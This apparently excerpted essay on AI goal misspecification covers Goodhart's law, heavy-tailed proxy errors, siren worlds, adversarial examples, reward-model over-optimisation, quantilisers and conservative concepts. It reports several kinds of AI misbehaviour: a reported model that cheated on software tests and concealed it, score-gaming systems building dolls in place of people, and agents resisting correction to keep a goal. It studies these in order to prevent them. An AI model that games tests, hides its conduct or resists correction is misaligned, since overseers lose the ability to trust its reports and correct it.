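The reply about preserving goals also has a gap. An agent can resist a change to its goal only if it can tell which future goal counts as the same one. When "present" divides into "at the desk" and "remote", both readings agree with the old goal in every case the old model could describe, so wanting to preserve that goal doesn't help the AI choose between them. Once it has adopted one, however, it has a reason to resist any correction, because it wants to preserve the goal it now has.

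## Does the goal keep its meaning when an AI pursues it hard?

An AI can keep exactly the same concept of a human and still go wrong when it pursues a goal about humans. The office AI recognises people by classifying whatever comes through the door, and most of that resembles its training examples. When it pursues a goal, it searches through everything it could bring about and picks whatever scores highest. Suppose its concept wrongly accepts one kind of object in a billion. The office may never contain such an object, but a thorough search will find it, and the AI will make it if it is easy to make.

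Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. A classifier learns a concept's boundary from negative examples, so these need to resemble the negative cases it will meet in use. When an AI builds things for the classifier to accept, the classifier needs examples of strange cases that nobody has photographed or labelled. They also quote Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser whose goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often set the others to extreme values. For example, if an AI's measure of a comfortable office covers temperature and noise but not fresh air, the AI may seal the windows permanently.

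The general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always wrong by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so the AI will pick the best one however hard it searches. The error does harm only if it varies between options, and the amount of harm depends on how it varies.

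### How much value does a high score imply?

Let *V* be the true value of an option and *X* the error in its score, so the score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores *s*, what is its true value on average?

Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to have produced the high score. Their expected values are therefore equal, and they must add up to *s*:

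E[*V* | *U* = *s*] = *s*/2

An option that scores 10 is worth only 5 on average, but the AI should still choose the highest-scoring option it can find, because options with higher scores are always worth more on average.

The result changes completely if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the last column of the table, the value is still standard normal, but the error comes from a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped and has a very heavy tail.

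| Score | Expected value with a normal error | Expected value with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, about 3% of options have an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. An option that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error. Selecting for higher scores helps at first, because the expected true value rises until the score is between 2 and 3, but after that a harder search mostly finds bigger errors.

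Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error's tail is heavy and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of the chosen option falls back to that of an average option as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit. They call the first result "catastrophic", but it only means that the AI does no better than picking at random. Selecting for high scores can't do worse than that as long as the error is independent of the value.

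To do worse, the AI needs options whose scores are too high because something valuable is missing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. If the value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, and both are normal, each extra point of score adds this much expected value:

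(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula gives one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider cases where the value varies more than the error, which makes the result always positive. But if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the error varies more than the value and tends to be larger for worse options. The formula then gives −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the value by a quarter of a point.

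They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which an option's value is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors coincide with low values. With one choice of their parameters, about one option in 400 scores above 20, and those options have an average value of about 1/400. An AI that chose among them would do far worse than one that picked at random from all the options.

The independence assumption makes proofs easier but is rarely realistic, and Kwa and colleagues accept that it seems to fail in practice. A proxy usually works in the situations that led people to choose it and stops working elsewhere. For example, a smile is normally a sign of a happy person, but it would be almost no evidence of happiness in a world with many more smiling dolls than people.

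### Cheap humans and attractive futures

Suppose an AI's goal is to have as many satisfied humans as possible, and it learned from video what a satisfied human is. It finds that a small doll that smiles, moves and thanks people also fits its concept. If a real satisfied person takes as much material and energy as 10,000 dolls, the AI can raise its score 10,000 times as much from the same resources by making dolls. The engineers may have checked the concept against every figure that ever entered the office and found no mistakes, because no such dolls existed until the AI made them.

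A better concept, based on hours of behaviour, might exclude the dolls, but the AI would then look for the next easiest thing that passes. If one powerful AI looks after independent people and another controls lifelike puppets, the second will score higher on almost any test that measures signs of satisfaction. Happy people get bored, argue and think about other things, but the puppets can show satisfaction all the time.

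An AI can also take a shortcut by changing what people want so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's 2012 design, which fixes the list of humans at one moment, fixes their values at that moment too. The AI keeps a model of each person as they were then. To score a possible future, it lets the modelled person explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Since the AI relies on these ratings, it would gain nothing by later changing what the real Anna wants.

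This closes one loophole, but the AI still searches for futures that look good to a model of Anna, and some very bad futures might look excellent. A *siren world* is a terrible future that passes every check people apply to it. Such worlds are probably possible, because a future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, which leaves plenty of room to hide suffering. A *marketing world* hides nothing in particular, but everything in it serves to impress the inspector, which may make it a bad place to live.

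The danger depends on how many futures the AI searches. Suppose that one future in a million is acceptable, one in a trillion is a siren world, and siren worlds look better than acceptable ones. If the AI samples 100 million futures at random and picks the best-looking, the sample will include about 100 acceptable futures and have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a siren world. If it samples 100 trillion, the sample will include about 100 siren worlds, and the AI will pick one of them. An AI that stopped at the first future to pass the checks would pick a siren world only about once in a million times, however many futures were possible.

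Nobody knows the real proportions, and a capable AI would not propose futures at random. People could also limit the search by choosing the options themselves. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible futures, which may be few enough to contain a good one and no siren world. But this fails if one of the decisions is whether to launch an AI that searches for attractive futures.

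### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers gave early evidence that a system can recognise things well and still misjudge inputs designed to get a particular label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with about 58% confidence and changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with about 99% confidence. *Adversarial examples* like this one show that the network lacked the concepts of panda and gibbon. It had learned patterns that accompany the animals in photographs, and these only partly match what people mean by the words.

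Researchers can reduce the problem by including adversarial examples in the training data, which makes classifiers more robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues changed pictures to get different labels from these robust classifiers, and found that the pictures often began to look like the new labels to people as well. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a learned concept as a target, because optimising against a robust concept can at least move in the right direction.

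However, this kind of training mainly protects against small changes to a picture, and an AI that can build things isn't restricted to small changes. Taylor and colleagues add that people find it hard to label very strange examples correctly, and that models trained on many such examples still get others wrong. The progress with images is evidence that some imperfect concepts can be useful as targets, but it doesn't show that one could still work under an unrestricted search.

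### When models chase a score

Language models provide a closer parallel, because developers train them to get high scores. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect of optimising too hard against such a model. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its choices, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

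The concept that was missing here was in the score. The smaller reward models had an incomplete idea of a good answer, and the optimisation found the gaps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much better data helps. If *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* measures how far training moves the answers from the original model's, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

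√min(log *M*, *K*)

So developers should stop optimising when *K* is about log *M*, because going further brings no more benefit and may do harm. More data allows more optimisation, but doubling the improvement requires log *M* to be four times as large, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted the experiments very well, though these also used a large reward model in place of people.

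The same thing has happened in practical tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on a proxy for good legal reasoning. Its answers became longer, with more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. Its accuracy on 84 test cases fell, and a diagnostic score meant to catch such behaviour failed to detect it. The training had taught the model to sound like an expert. The model had been more accurate beforehand, so a lack of legal concepts doesn't explain the decline.

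GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, is a stronger example of a goal aimed at something else. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

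| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

According to R&D World, the confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. (OpenAI had required approval of METR's post, so the account is not fully independent.)

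The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited faults in the test software, found answers it was not supposed to see and tried to conceal this afterwards. Sol probably would not have hidden what it did unless it had some idea that the testers would object. If so, it had the concept of what they wanted and pursued a passing result anyway, so a better concept of honest work might not have changed its behavior much.

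Greater capability doesn't clearly make these problems better or worse. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of earlier findings with some new measurements, more capable agents often get higher scores but lower true rewards when the reward is flawed. But larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, and in one comparison a language model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two reward models and found that most of the distributions looked light-tailed, which suggests that extreme errors were rare. They warn that the errors of future models may have heavier tails.

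### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues suggest giving the AI a *conservative concept*, which covers only clear and fairly typical cases. Suppose engineers show an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make screwdrivers. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make extremely small ones, because they are cheap to make and fit the rule. If it learns the narrowest possible rule, only the original 10,000 will count as screwdrivers, and it can't make more because it can't copy those exactly. The engineers want a rule between these two, which allows new screwdrivers but only fairly typical ones.

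One way to get a conservative concept is to train a second network to tell the AI's products from real examples, and have the AI try to fool it. But the second network might detect tiny differences that the AI can't remove, such as a slightly different shade of paint, and reject every new screwdriver. Another option is to count something as a screwdriver only if no reasonable reading of the examples would exclude it, which requires the AI to recognise ambiguous cases. Taylor and colleagues accept that nobody has yet defined a reasonable conservative concept.

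A concept of a screwdriver that is a little too narrow does little harm, and an AI that recognised only cut gems as diamonds would still make a lot of diamonds. But a narrow concept of a human leaves out real people who are atypical, such as an unconscious patient on a ventilator or a newborn baby with a rare disease. The AI should use a narrow concept when it decides whose commands to obey or whether it has made somebody happy, and a wide one when it decides whom it might hurt. It would then not count a doll as a satisfied person, but it would check carefully before throwing away anything that might be alive.

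### Limits on optimisation

If hard optimisation causes the trouble, engineers could build an AI that tries less hard. The simplest version accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues show how this can fail with an AI that must be 99.9% sure of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it easily meets the requirement.

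A *quantiliser* chooses at random from the best actions, for example the top 1%, that some safe source would produce, such as a model of ordinary office workers. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as the source makes it. If an office worker would do something disastrous once in a billion actions, the AI will do so at most once in 10 million. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous, but it gets weaker as the task gets harder. If only one worker in a million would find a solution, the AI must choose from the best millionth of actions to be likely to find it, and the limit on disasters rises to one in a thousand. Engineers also need a source whose typical actions are safe and whose best ones are useful, which is hard to find for tasks that nobody has done before.

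Developers of language models already use a related limit, which penalises a model for moving too far from the original version. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the errors in the score have a heavy tail. Suppose that one in a billion of the original model's answers gets a mistaken score of a billion. A new model that gives such answers one time in a million will raise its average score by about 1,000. By the usual measure, it has moved less than 0.00001 from the original, whereas picking the best of 1,000 ordinary answers counts as a move of about 6. The penalty is therefore tiny, and nearly all the answers are no better than before. Capping the score would prevent this particular failure.

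Even so, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limiting an AI's capabilities. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces good outcomes. But the right amount is hard to know in advance, and a company that builds a slightly less limited AI may get better results for a while.

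### Asking people

People can correct a score as its faults appear. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. A person's approval is also a score an AI can aim at. If the office AI searches millions of plans and shows Anna the one she is most likely to approve, she is inspecting the marketing worlds, and her question to the AI has become part of the test it is trying to pass.

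Her answers are more useful if she gives them before the AI searches for a plan. If the AI asks whether an unconscious patient counts as a person before it has a plan that depends on the answer, it has less reason to steer her towards a particular answer. She can also rule out whole kinds of plan, such as those that involve changing what she wants. This approach still relies on somebody thinking of the right questions. According to the review of scaling results, oversight also succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows.

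### Are indirect goals less fragile?

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano called goals such as "do whatever it is that people want" less fragile than a direct description of human values. He was replying to a worry that a slightly wrong model of a mind would be useless. He argued that small errors lead to bad predictions, so anyone who watches real people can quickly rule out the faulty models.

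This is a good argument about errors that evidence can correct, because an indirect goal gives the AI a reason to listen to corrections. An indirect goal also depends directly on far fewer concepts than a full list of human values would, so a search would have fewer concepts it could exploit.

But an AI that optimises hard can still go wrong through errors in the concepts that remain. If its concept of people includes dolls, "do whatever people want" gives it a reason to make dolls with simple wants. Its concept of wanting may be wrong too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a value-learning AI that becomes confident that humans ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure. It might then gather as many resources as possible and use them to put people on opiates. People's objections would no longer change its mind, because it would think it already knew what they valued.

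Christiano's other suggestion, "when the time comes, ask people", keeps its meaning better because it names an action. An AI that maximised the number of people it had asked could go wrong in the usual ways, but an AI that asks Anna before it does anything drastic isn't searching for the strangest thing that counts as asking. It only has to recognise the woman at the desk as a human, which is the kind of task it learned from its training examples.
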